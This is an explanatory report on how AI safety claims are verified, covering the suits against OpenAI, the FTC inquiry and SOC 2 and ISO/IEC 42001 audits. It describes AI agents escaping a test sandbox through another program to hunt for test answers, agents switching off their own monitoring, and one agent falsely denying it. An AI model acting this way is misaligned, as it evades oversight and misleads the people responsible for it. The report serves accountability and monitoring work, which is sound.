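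OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Carnegie writers also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Other critics argue that verification would not be enough. Gallagher argues that companies write the rules they are judged by and will converge on the weakest. In her view, an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, after separating what the framework requires from what it only encourages or allows. OpenAI describes the safeguards in the framework's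 appendix as illustrations and not a definitive checklist, which supports their point.

Gallagher's model is financial accounting. In the US, an independent board of experts, rather than the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply, and the SEC oversees the board. She also mentions a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods for achieving them.

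Ball has defended the law's refusal to prescribe safeguards as arguably a strength. He argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. The disputes partly support him. If California had written xAI's 50% rule into law, every developer would now have to meet a threshold that is a poor measure of whether a model is safe. A legal requirement based on long-range autonomy would depend on something that OpenAI, at least, could not measure well.

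But Ball's argument about who should write the standards is not a reason to let a company decide whether it has met them. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still want an outsider to read the Preparedness Framework, examine the model and rule on what OpenAI was required to do before the release. Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards. They differ mainly on whether anyone outside the companies could write better ones soon.

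### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Gallagher groups it with SB 53 as a law that penalizes companies for breaking their own rules but leaves them to verify their own compliance.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must prepare technical documentation that EU officials can review, CIO Dive notes. California mostly receives only summaries of comparable material.

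The EU code also requires the tiers for each risk to be measurable and at least one to lie beyond what the model has reached, according to the passages that METR reproduces. SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it sets its thresholds. If Astra's Critical rating corresponds to tier 3, Astra has reached the highest tier for cyberattacks in OpenAI's public document, and OpenAI would need a fourth to satisfy the EU code. OpenAI may already have one, since the public document is only a summary of the framework it keeps for the EU.

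## The lawsuits and federal inquiry over OpenAI's safety statements

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its models had carried out in July. SB 53 had been in force since January, but Bonta brought the case under two older, more general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. Several other states have sued over the safety of ChatGPT, and the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

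In July, during a test of hacking skills, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI models escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Nobody disputes that the attack happened, but people disagree about how much of it OpenAI should have foreseen and whether it had described its precautions honestly.

### Alleged assurances and alleged conduct

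The first two columns below come from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and remain allegations. The third column draws on a statement OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July and later updated, and on its longer August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What California alleges | What OpenAI has published |
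| --- | --- | --- |
| It monitored its models robustly and oversaw tests constantly | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | One team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a security incident in early July did not grasp the wider problem |
| Its test environments were secure enough to hold the models | The environment was "flawed and exploitable" | The models got around the controls meant to isolate them |
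| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately omitted or removed protections during tests and training | It left some safeguards off on purpose, to measure how well the models could hack |

The last row is less damning than it looks, because testers have to switch off the filters that would stop a model from hacking to measure how well it can hack, and safety frameworks depend on such measurements. But with the filters off, the isolated environment and the monitoring were the main protection for outsiders, so OpenAI had more reason than usual to make sure that both worked.

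Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, which the complaint's introduction paraphrases. If the company promised only "appropriate safeguards", it can argue that this was puffery. A claim that it monitored every test continuously would be a statement of fact, which a court could check against the company's logs.

Even "monitoring" is ambiguous. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. A member of the public who reads the word may picture an engineer watching a screen.

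OpenAI had also disclosed one weakness in February, when it wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it reviewed the model's actions inside the company only after they happened. OpenAI could cite this to show that it never claimed constant oversight of everything its models did, but California could use the same disclosure as evidence that the company knew about the weakness five months before the attack.

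According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The incidents the complaint describes include attacks on a foreign government's health databases and on OpenAI's own systems. The total is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, how serious each case was and how many tests it ran. In late July the company said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack.

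It also matters when OpenAI learned of the 80 cases. If it knew about dozens of them before July, it would struggle to present the attack as a surprise. If it found most of them afterwards by searching old records, they mainly suggest that its monitoring had missed them.

### Who noticed the attack first?

According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. But in its published account, OpenAI credits its own security monitoring, which raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI says its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and that it then notified the company. The accounts may differ partly over what counts as being informed, because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

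According to OpenAI, a control operated, but late. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, eight days before the alert, and Hugging Face's staff had already stopped them by the time the two companies spoke. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack at all. The company's records should show which version is right, but neither fits well with constant oversight.

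### Why not rely on SB 53?

SB 53 mostly concerns catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident. California's Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) explains that this law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. To decide whether a practice is fraudulent, California courts ask whether it is likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

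The general law also covers promises that SB 53 may not cover. The state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. By July, OpenAI had designated a different document as its framework under SB 53, so breaking a Preparedness Framework rule did not automatically violate SB 53. It could still make OpenAI's public assurances misleading.

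California could win its public nuisance claim by proving that OpenAI's tests were dangerous, even if everything the company had told the public was true. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. If the court found the tests reasonably safe, the state could still argue that OpenAI had exaggerated its precautions.

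The public nuisance claim fits the facts less well. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the fears in the complaint include agents interfering with power grids and hospital systems, which the Hugging Face attack did not do. OpenAI can also argue that it has since fixed the problem. California's best answer is the number of incidents, because a company that has lost control of its agents 80 times has a harder time showing that the danger was a single flaw in one test environment.

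The remedies also differ. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the new suit, California wants a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, and the profits from the allegedly unlawful practices. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it might count them another way, such as by the number of people misled.

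The injunction probably matters more to the state than the penalties. According to Headwaters Wire's summary, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, but would need a judge's permission to stop following an injunction.

More plaintiffs can also sue under general laws. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but other states have their own consumer protection laws. In August a coalition of attorneys general warned in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI might have broken such laws. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

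The nonprofits cite the companies' warnings about AI against them, arguing that a company that predicts disaster cannot claim to be surprised by one. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI could foresee this attack because it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI's reports offer a partial defence, because the agents relied on previously unknown software flaws. But exploits should not have been very surprising in a test meant to measure how well the models could exploit software.

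The main drawback of such broad laws is that they give developers little guidance. Under SB 53, a company can at least read its own framework to see what it has to do. Neither unfair competition law nor nuisance law specifies how isolated a test environment must be or how quickly somebody must notice an escape. A judge may have to decide these questions after the event, with no agreed technical standard, and then write an order that still makes sense when the models have changed.

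### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the incident to understand and address misaligned activity by its models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) lists the steps he cited: publishing detailed technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards, and creating a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. Pusateri also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, and that it would go on cooperating with Bonta's office and telling it what the company learns, in support of "strong, practical safety standards" for all AI developers.

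The first point has some factual support. Among other incidents, the nonprofits' complaint cites a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. If every leading developer has trouble containing its agents, it is harder to call OpenAI unusually careless. But other companies' failures don't make OpenAI's statements true. If anything, knowing that the whole industry had the problem was a reason to be cautious about promising secure tests.

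California disputes that OpenAI has been transparent. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can be open about its best-known incident while withholding details of dozens of others. OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on how the models behaved.

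The steps Pusateri lists all came after the attack. They are relevant to whether a court still needs to order changes, but they do not address the allegation that OpenAI had already misled people about its testing.

### Sorting OpenAI's own statements

OpenAI's public statements since July mix principles, commitments and claims about controls. "We take misalignment seriously" is a principle. Bonta could respond with an embarrassing list of incidents, but OpenAI could reply that it took each one seriously and had not yet solved the problem.

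On 21 July OpenAI wrote that it was "improving and adding stronger protections around future training and evaluations". This is mainly a commitment, and a weak one, since it has no date and almost any new measure would count as "stronger". The August account is more useful because it lists measures an inspector could look for: more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and tighter control over who can reach the model weights.

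The July statement, which disclosed that the models had escaped, also makes a claim about a control: "Our benchmarks run in a highly isolated environment". The claim had some basis, because restrictions on internet access did exist, but they did not hold against these models, which was a failure of design effectiveness. The word "highly" also makes the claim hard to disprove, because nobody has said how much isolation it requires.

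A week later OpenAI said more precisely that the test environment had not given the models direct internet access. This was true, but the agents had reached the internet through another program on OpenAI's network. Anyone who had read that statement before July would probably have felt safer than they were. A buyer who sees such a claim should ask whether the vendor has also tested for indirect routes.

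OpenAI made all of these statements after the attack, so they cannot be the assurances that allegedly misled the public beforehand.

### The suits over ChatGPT

In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and the common law. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Fortune (2026) reports further allegations that OpenAI falsely assured users the product was safe, played down dangerous errors and collected data from minors without meaningful parental oversight.

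The alleged internal warnings could be the most important evidence. In the SolarWinds case, the fraud claim survived largely because employees had allegedly privately contradicted the company's public statements. If Florida has documents in which OpenAI's staff called ChatGPT unsafe for children while the company was telling parents it was safe, it has a similar case. If the warnings concerned something narrower, such as a feature that OpenAI later fixed, they would be much weaker evidence.

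By the end of October at least eight states were suing OpenAI. According to Boone, they allege that ChatGPT harms children, and that it misleads adults with unsafe medical advice, feeds their paranoia and coaches some users towards suicide or violence. They also allege that OpenAI's chatbots pretend to be compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. OpenAI responded that it had built safety protections into ChatGPT for children, which is a claim that controls exist, and that it would continue to improve the model, which is a commitment.

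A single terrible conversation does not show that the protections are missing, because a safeguard that works 99% of the time will still fail often in a product with a huge number of users. But that doesn't justify calling the product safe without qualification. A parent would want to know how often the protections fail when a teenager talks about suicide, and whether they work for a teenager who has given a false age. The states could test both by having people pose as teenagers. OpenAI could respond with its own failure rates, if it has measured them.

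Such evidence would be nearly useless in California's case, which concerns different safeguards and victims. The people in the ChatGPT suits used the product or were close to someone who did, while Hugging Face was attacked by agents that OpenAI had never offered to the public. California accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but complains that it leaves them off in testing. OpenAI could therefore have excellent protections for teenagers and dangerously weak ones in its laboratory, or the reverse. A buyer who reads that OpenAI's models "have safeguards" needs to ask which models, and where they are running.

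### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October it sent demands for information, which reportedly cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing material. The FTC can investigate a company without accusing it of wrongdoing, and it may end this investigation without bringing a case.

Outsiders can read a company's marketing, and sometimes its incident reports, but they rarely see records of how its safeguards performed on a given day. With all three, the FTC could find out when a company published a claim such as "we monitor our agents" and check what the monitoring was catching at the time. It could also ask what evidence the company had for the claim then. The Workado case showed that the agency can act against an unsupported claim without testing the product.

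The FTC would still have to show that a claim mattered to customers. That is easy for a claim that ChatGPT is safe for children but harder for one about test environments, since few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker isolates unreleased models. A business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its computer systems has more reason to care, because it relies on OpenAI to notice when an agent does something it shouldn't.

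### Monitoring that agents switched off

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had twice weakened the systems that monitor them. On 3 October an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October, in which an agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving and then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

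OpenAI reported that both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken it. It suggested this could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but admitted it had no "satisfying explanation". Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the company did not rank the incidents among its most severe.

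These small incidents may be more instructive than the large one in July for anyone assessing a safety claim. Suppose OpenAI had told a customer on 2 October that its security team received automatic alerts about what its agents were doing. The statement would presumably have been true that day. By the next day, the alerts had stopped working for at least one system, although nobody at the company had decided to change anything. The control still existed and may have been well designed in other respects.

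A security team can easily miss such a failure because it may take the absence of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. To catch it, the team can trigger a harmless test alert at regular intervals and check that it arrives. The company can also withhold agents' permission to change the systems that monitor them. The false denial in the second case also shows why a company should not accept an agent's own report as proof that a monitor is running.

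To OpenAI's credit, it noticed both failures within weeks and published them. Bonta then cited them in his complaint, along with a later OpenAI study which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. That would be a loss, because much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from OpenAI. But California alleges that OpenAI chose what to reveal and withheld the rest. If the state wins, it could ask the court to make OpenAI report every loss of control to a regulator, which would make the public record less dependent on what the company is willing to publish.

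## SOC 2: how auditors test whether controls operated

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's controls comes from occasions when they failed, but business customers usually want evidence before they sign a contract. Many ask a software supplier for its SOC 2 report, in which an accountant reports on the supplier's controls for security and related matters. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules. In *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans*, testimony on behalf of the AICPA, whose members sell these reports, Blanco-Best (2022) called them the "gold standard" for managing the risk from outside suppliers. For a SOC 2 report, the accountant can test whether a control ran, which none of the scorecards and few of the lawsuits have done.

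### From description to opinion

The company's management first describes the system it wants examined, including what the service does and which controls protect it. Management also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are sound. The auditor then examines whether the assertion is true.

SOC 2 auditors assess a company's controls against the trust services criteria, a list of requirements set out in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). An examination can cover one or more of the five categories in the title. One criterion requires a company to restrict physical access to its facilities and protected information to authorised people. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", features that a good control might have, but the auditor does not have to check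 every one.

Colby (2023) points out in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the criteria do not define controls, so each company chooses its own. One company might restrict access to a server room with badge readers and another with a guard.

The company also largely chooses what the controls have to achieve. Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 examination those objectives are the system's requirements and the company's commitments to customers. The AICPA counts as a commitment anything management has declared to customers about how a system performs, whether in a contract or a public statement, so SolarWinds' Security Statement would probably have counted. As with the safety frameworks under SB 53, a company that has promised little has less to fulfill.

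Finally, the auditor tests the controls and gives an opinion. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the description was fair and the controls met the criteria in all material respects. A qualified opinion means the same, except for particular problems the auditor identifies. An adverse opinion means the problems are too serious and widespread to treat as exceptions. Even a clean opinion offers only "reasonable assurance", since people make mistakes and find ways around controls.

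### Type I and Type II

A Type I report covers the description and the design of the controls on a single date. A company could install an approval system the day before that date and abandon it the day after, and the report would still be correct. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

Type II reports cover periods of very different lengths. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2025), on a software service from a materials-engineering company, covers only the three months from 27 November 2023. QuesTek's 2026 report of the same name covers a full year. A quarterly control would have run about once in the first period and four times in the second.

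A SOC 3 report also contains the auditor's opinion on whether controls operated, but it leaves out the details of the tests, so readers have to trust the auditor's conclusion.

### Testing who can reach the model weights

Suppose an AI vendor lists this control: "Each quarter, the head of security reviews everyone with access to model weights and revokes access for anyone who no longer needs it." An auditor is preparing a Type II report covering January to December.

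The auditor first establishes the **population**, meaning every occasion on which the control should have run, which here is four reviews. The auditor must also check that each review covered everyone. If copies of the weights sit in three storage systems and the head of security reviewed the users of only two, the control missed people even though it ran on schedule.

The auditor next chooses a **sample**, perhaps two of the four reviews. If the vendor skipped one review, a random sample of two has a 50% chance of missing it. Examining all four would take little more work, so a buyer who cares about this control should check how many the auditor examined.

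For each review in the sample, the auditor asks for evidence. A manager's statement that the review took place is weak evidence. A list of accounts exported from the storage system on the day of the review is much stronger, especially with the reviewer's dated decisions and records showing that engineers then removed the accounts she had marked.

Suppose in the June review she marked five accounts for removal, and one of them still worked in August. That is an **exception**, a case where the control did not operate as described. The auditor would want to know why it happened, whether anyone had used the account, and whether another control, such as two-person approval for copying weights, would have prevented a theft.

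The auditor must list the exception in the report's table of test results, then judge whether it also affects the opinion. If the two-person rule worked all year, the auditor might reasonably decide that the vendor still met the access criterion and give a clean opinion.

A test without exceptions would still not show that the reviews were strict. The head of security might have approved everyone on the list every quarter.

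Sample size matters more for controls that run hundreds of times a year. Suppose the vendor also promises to cut off departing employees' access within a day, and the auditor checks 25 departures and finds no delays. The true rate of late removals could still be as high as about one in nine, by the arithmetic used earlier for Pieces' hospital summaries. If 5% of all removals were late, a sample of 25 would contain no late ones 28% of the time.

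### Two examinations, two opinions

The Illinois Department of Innovation and Technology hosts computer systems for other state agencies. The Illinois Office of the Auditor General's *Department of Innovation and Technology Information Technology Hosting Services System* (2025) summarises a SOC 2 examination of that service for the year to 30 June 2025. The department skipped a quarterly review of who could enter its main computing facility and two other buildings. It was also late in cutting off system access for two of the 34 departed users the auditors tested, and could not produce badge removal forms for seven of 46. The auditors gave a qualified opinion.

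Prog Leasing, an American lease-to-own company, had an examination covering the same twelve months. Its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) shows that the auditor sampled 25 critical vulnerabilities, the most serious kind of security flaw, and found that the company had fixed every one late. If the sample was random, the company probably fixed at least 89% of all its critical vulnerabilities late. The auditor also found that three of 25 new employees had not acknowledged the code of conduct, but still gave a clean opinion.

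Both opinions may be defensible. The Illinois failures were spread over several areas, and Prog Leasing's other controls may have made up for its slow repairs. But Prog Leasing's auditor did not explain its judgement in the opinion letter, and 25 late repairs out of 25 look at least as serious as two late removals out of 34. A buyer who compared only the opinions would conclude that only Prog Leasing had passed.

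The rest of the document is much more informative than the opinion on page 7. On page 193, Prog Leasing's management explains that it had no team dedicated to fixing vulnerabilities until the middle of the year, and that it will keep missing its 30-day deadline until it has cleared a "huge backlog". The auditor did not check this explanation, but a customer could ask how large the backlog is now. Prog Leasing also set the deadline itself, and if it had allowed a year, the same repairs might have produced no exceptions.

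### What to look for in a report

| What to check | In Prog Leasing's report | What it could mean with an AI vendor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | One leasing system, run from sites in Utah and Arizona | The report may cover the chatbot but not the computers on which the vendor trains its models |
| Period | July 2024 to June 2025 | The vendor may have released its current model after the period ended |
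| Exceptions | Late security repairs and missing acknowledgements of the code of conduct | An exception matters most if the buyer is relying on that control |
| Excluded subcontractors | Amazon Web Services and the data centre company Flexential | The models may run on another company's hardware, which the auditor never examined |
| Controls left to the customer | The auditor did not test the controls that customers are supposed to have | The customer may have to remove its own former employees' accounts |

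Readers of a SOC 2 report need to take the most care with subcontractors, because the auditor may not have tested their controls. According to the AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), management can include a subcontractor's services in its description or carve them out, which means leaving them out. Prog Leasing carved out both of its subcontractors. Its report lists controls that Amazon should have, such as ending physical access to data centres within 24 hours of a worker's departure. Prog Leasing's auditor did not test those controls, so a customer who wants to know whether Amazon follows them needs a report on Amazon.

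How the auditor tested each control also matters, because "no exceptions noted" can follow a thorough test or a weak one. To check that Prog Leasing restricted powerful accounts to authorised staff, the auditor interviewed the director of information security and inspected lists of the people who held such accounts. But to check the privacy control that the company documents breaches of its privacy notice and takes corrective action, the auditor read the privacy policy and the notice on the website. Those documents show what the company says it will do about a breach, but give almost no evidence of what it did. For the control that the company reviews its internal controls every year, the auditor looked at slides from a staff meeting on cybersecurity.

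### What the criteria leave out

None of the five categories sets a standard for how an AI model behaves. A vendor can have a clean opinion in all five while its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because the criteria mostly concern who can get into a system, whether it stays running and what happens to the data in it. The AICPA wrote the criteria in 2017 and revised the points of focus in 2022, but Colby notes that the revision left the criteria unchanged. The AICPA still supplied the 2022 version in November 2026, according to Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

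Processing integrity comes closest, since it requires a system's processing to be "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized" to meet the company's objectives. The AICPA says it addresses whether systems perform their intended functions without error. A vendor that had promised customers a maximum error rate could arguably bring its controls over that rate into the examination. But the criteria set no maximum error rate, and if a vendor has promised nothing about its model's answers, the auditor has no such objective to consider.

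A vendor could also list a safety procedure as one of its controls, such as requiring a named manager to sign off on a red-teaming report before each release. The auditor could then check the year's releases against the signatures. That would be good evidence that the sign-offs happened, and most vendors offer less. But the auditor, as an accountant, would not normally judge the quality of the red-teaming. A different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI.

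A SOC 2 report is therefore strong evidence for some safety claims, such as "Access to model weights requires two-person approval," but irrelevant to others. A salesperson who offers one in response to a question about harmful outputs has not answered the question.

### When the company pays its own auditor

The company being examined chooses and pays the auditor. A qualified opinion can reduce the company's sales, and the company can hire a different auditor next year, so the auditor has a financial reason to be lenient. Customers would benefit from a strict audit, but they don't pay for it. Some may not read the report, and those who only want to tick a box don't need a strict auditor. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 has become a "checkbox exercise".

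Accountants also sell advice on preparing for an examination. Blanco-Best lists two such services: helping a company write its system description, and a "readiness assessment" that finds weak controls in advance. Such advice can improve security, but a firm that has helped to build the controls is poorly placed to criticise them. The AICPA warns that designing or installing an audit client's information systems may threaten an accountant's independence.

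Outsiders seldom know how good a company's controls are, so it is hard to measure how much any of this matters. The privacy seals that websites began displaying in the late 1990s are a useful exception. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged websites up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared the seals with data from SiteAdvisor, whose software automatically visited websites, signed up at each one with a new email address, and installed any programs on offer to see what happened.

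Of the 924 popular sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, for example because they sent large amounts of junk mail or installed spyware. Among about 528,000 sites without the seal, the figure was 2.5%. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for each site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the people keenest to get something are those who least deserve it. A seal should make a visitor more confident only if

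P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

that is, if good sites are more likely to have the seal than bad ones. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones did. A dubious site has more to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep such sites out. It relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves and reportedly revoked only two certifications in its first ten years.

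TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. The process was therefore more than a formality, but a site could meet the requirement by rewording its privacy policy. A better objection is that a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, because the rules did not forbid sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that visitors took the seal as a sign of generally good conduct. If he was right, the seal misled them even if TRUSTe applied its rules properly.

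TRUSTe told the public on its website that it recertified every company each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. By the FTC's account, TRUSTe described a control as operating when it often was not. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting how it certified companies, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March.

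The fee cannot be the whole explanation, because a rival certifier, BBBOnLine, charged nearly as much and seems to have done better. Only three of its 287 sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, about 1%, compared with 2.5% of sites in general. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and Edelman thinks this made the difference, though with so few sites it could be due to chance. Most websites that could choose their certifier chose the easier one. BBBOnLine was also slow, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed its privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because few sites wanted it.

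### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 similar doubts arose about SOC 2 itself. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certifications quickly. An anonymous post, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), accused it of faking customers' compliance. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusation is that Delve fabricated evidence of its customers' controls and sent those customers to audit firms that approved the reports without real scrutiny. IANS, a security research firm, treats both claims as unproven. Delve disputes them, and Inc. reports that the company attributes the similarity between reports to the industry's standard templates.

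That explanation is plausible up to a point. The Illinois and Prog Leasing opinions come from unrelated examinations, yet long passages match almost word for word because auditors follow the AICPA's model wording. Descriptions of tests are formulaic too. But two companies with different staff and software are unlikely to have the same system description or the same exceptions, so a customer with reports from two suppliers could compare those parts.

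If the accusations are true, the problem is worse than leniency. A lenient auditor examines real evidence but excuses too much, and a careful reader can sometimes notice this in the table of tests, as with Prog Leasing's privacy policy. Fabricated evidence would not be visible there, because the table would describe convincing tests that nobody had carried out. IANS warns that the companies that relied on flawed certifications may face legal consequences, as well as the firm that arranged them.

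### What keeps auditors honest

Auditors have reasons to be careful that TRUSTe did not have. Only a licensed accounting firm can sign a SOC 2 report, and it can lose its licence for bad work or be sued for negligence. TRUSTe's terms prohibited visitors from relying on its certifications. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes, though he noted that similar claims against auditors and credit rating agencies had had mixed results.

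Accounting firms that do this work also undergo peer review, in which another firm periodically checks a selection of their engagements. This should catch an auditor who keeps no evidence of any tests, but it is less likely to change a borderline opinion. The firm under review also usually hires its own reviewer, which creates the same conflict of interest as a company hiring its own auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter independence rules for audits of AI companies, including terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor.

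The setting of the Illinois examination was more independent, since the state's Auditor General released the results rather than the department being examined. The Auditor General reported an adverse opinion on the same hosting service for the year to June 2023, and qualified opinions followed in 2024 and 2025. The auditor may have been more willing to criticise the department because it had less to fear from it, though the department's controls may also have been bad.

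The best defence of SOC 2 is the detail in the full report. Prog Leasing paid its auditor, and the auditor still recorded that all 25 repairs in the sample were late. A customer who reads the test results can decide that late repairs rule the supplier out, even if the auditor considers them immaterial.

But the detail in a SOC 2 report helps only people who can get the report. These reports are meant for current and prospective customers, business partners, regulators and others who know enough about the system to interpret them. Illinois Auditor General Mautino doesn't distribute full SOC reports, because publishing them could endanger the systems they describe, and refers requests to the department. A bank choosing an AI supplier can usually read the full report after signing a confidentiality agreement. Someone who uses the same company's chatbot at home may see only a SOC 2 logo on its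 website, which is little more informative than a TRUSTe seal.

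## ISO/IEC 42001: what an AI management certificate covers

A vendor can seek an AI-specific certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO, 2023). The certificate means that an outside auditor found a working system for managing AI, with assigned duties, procedures for finding risks and records of what people did. It doesn't mean that the auditor tested a model or found a product safe.

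Vendors sometimes claim that certification proves more than an audit can show. Anaplan, which sells business planning software, tells customers that an independently audited system "actually proves" a vendor's commitments to transparency and accountability. An audit can show that a company has procedures meant to keep it accountable, and that staff followed them in the cases the auditor checked. A customer who wants to know how often the software's forecasts are wrong needs other evidence.

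### What the company has to set up

The standard follows the same outline as ISO's older standards for managing quality (ISO 9001) and environmental effects (ISO 14001). The table shows how a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might meet the main requirements, and how much each requirement leaves to the company's judgement.

| Required part | What the company might do | What it decides for itself |
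| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Include the team that builds the ranking tool | Which teams and products to include |
| AI policy | Have senior managers sign a statement that the tool should treat applicants fairly | What "fairly" means |
| Risk assessment | Find that the tool may mark down people with career breaks | How much risk to accept |
| Impact assessment | Work out what a wrong rejection costs an applicant, and who suffers most | How to weigh that cost against other aims |
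| Statement of applicability | List its controls, such as a bias test before each update | Which controls are necessary |
| Internal audit and management review | Check whether staff ran the bias tests, then decide what to fix | How often to check and what to fix first |

The impact assessment is the most distinctive part of the standard. It must cover the individuals, groups and societies that the AI affects, including applicants who never chose to use the product, whereas a security standard mainly protects a company's systems and the data in them.

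The statement of applicability is probably the most useful document for an outsider. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, testing and suppliers. The company can leave some out or add its own, but it has to justify each choice in the statement. A buyer can then see whether the company decided, for instance, that it didn't need to tell users about the system's limits.

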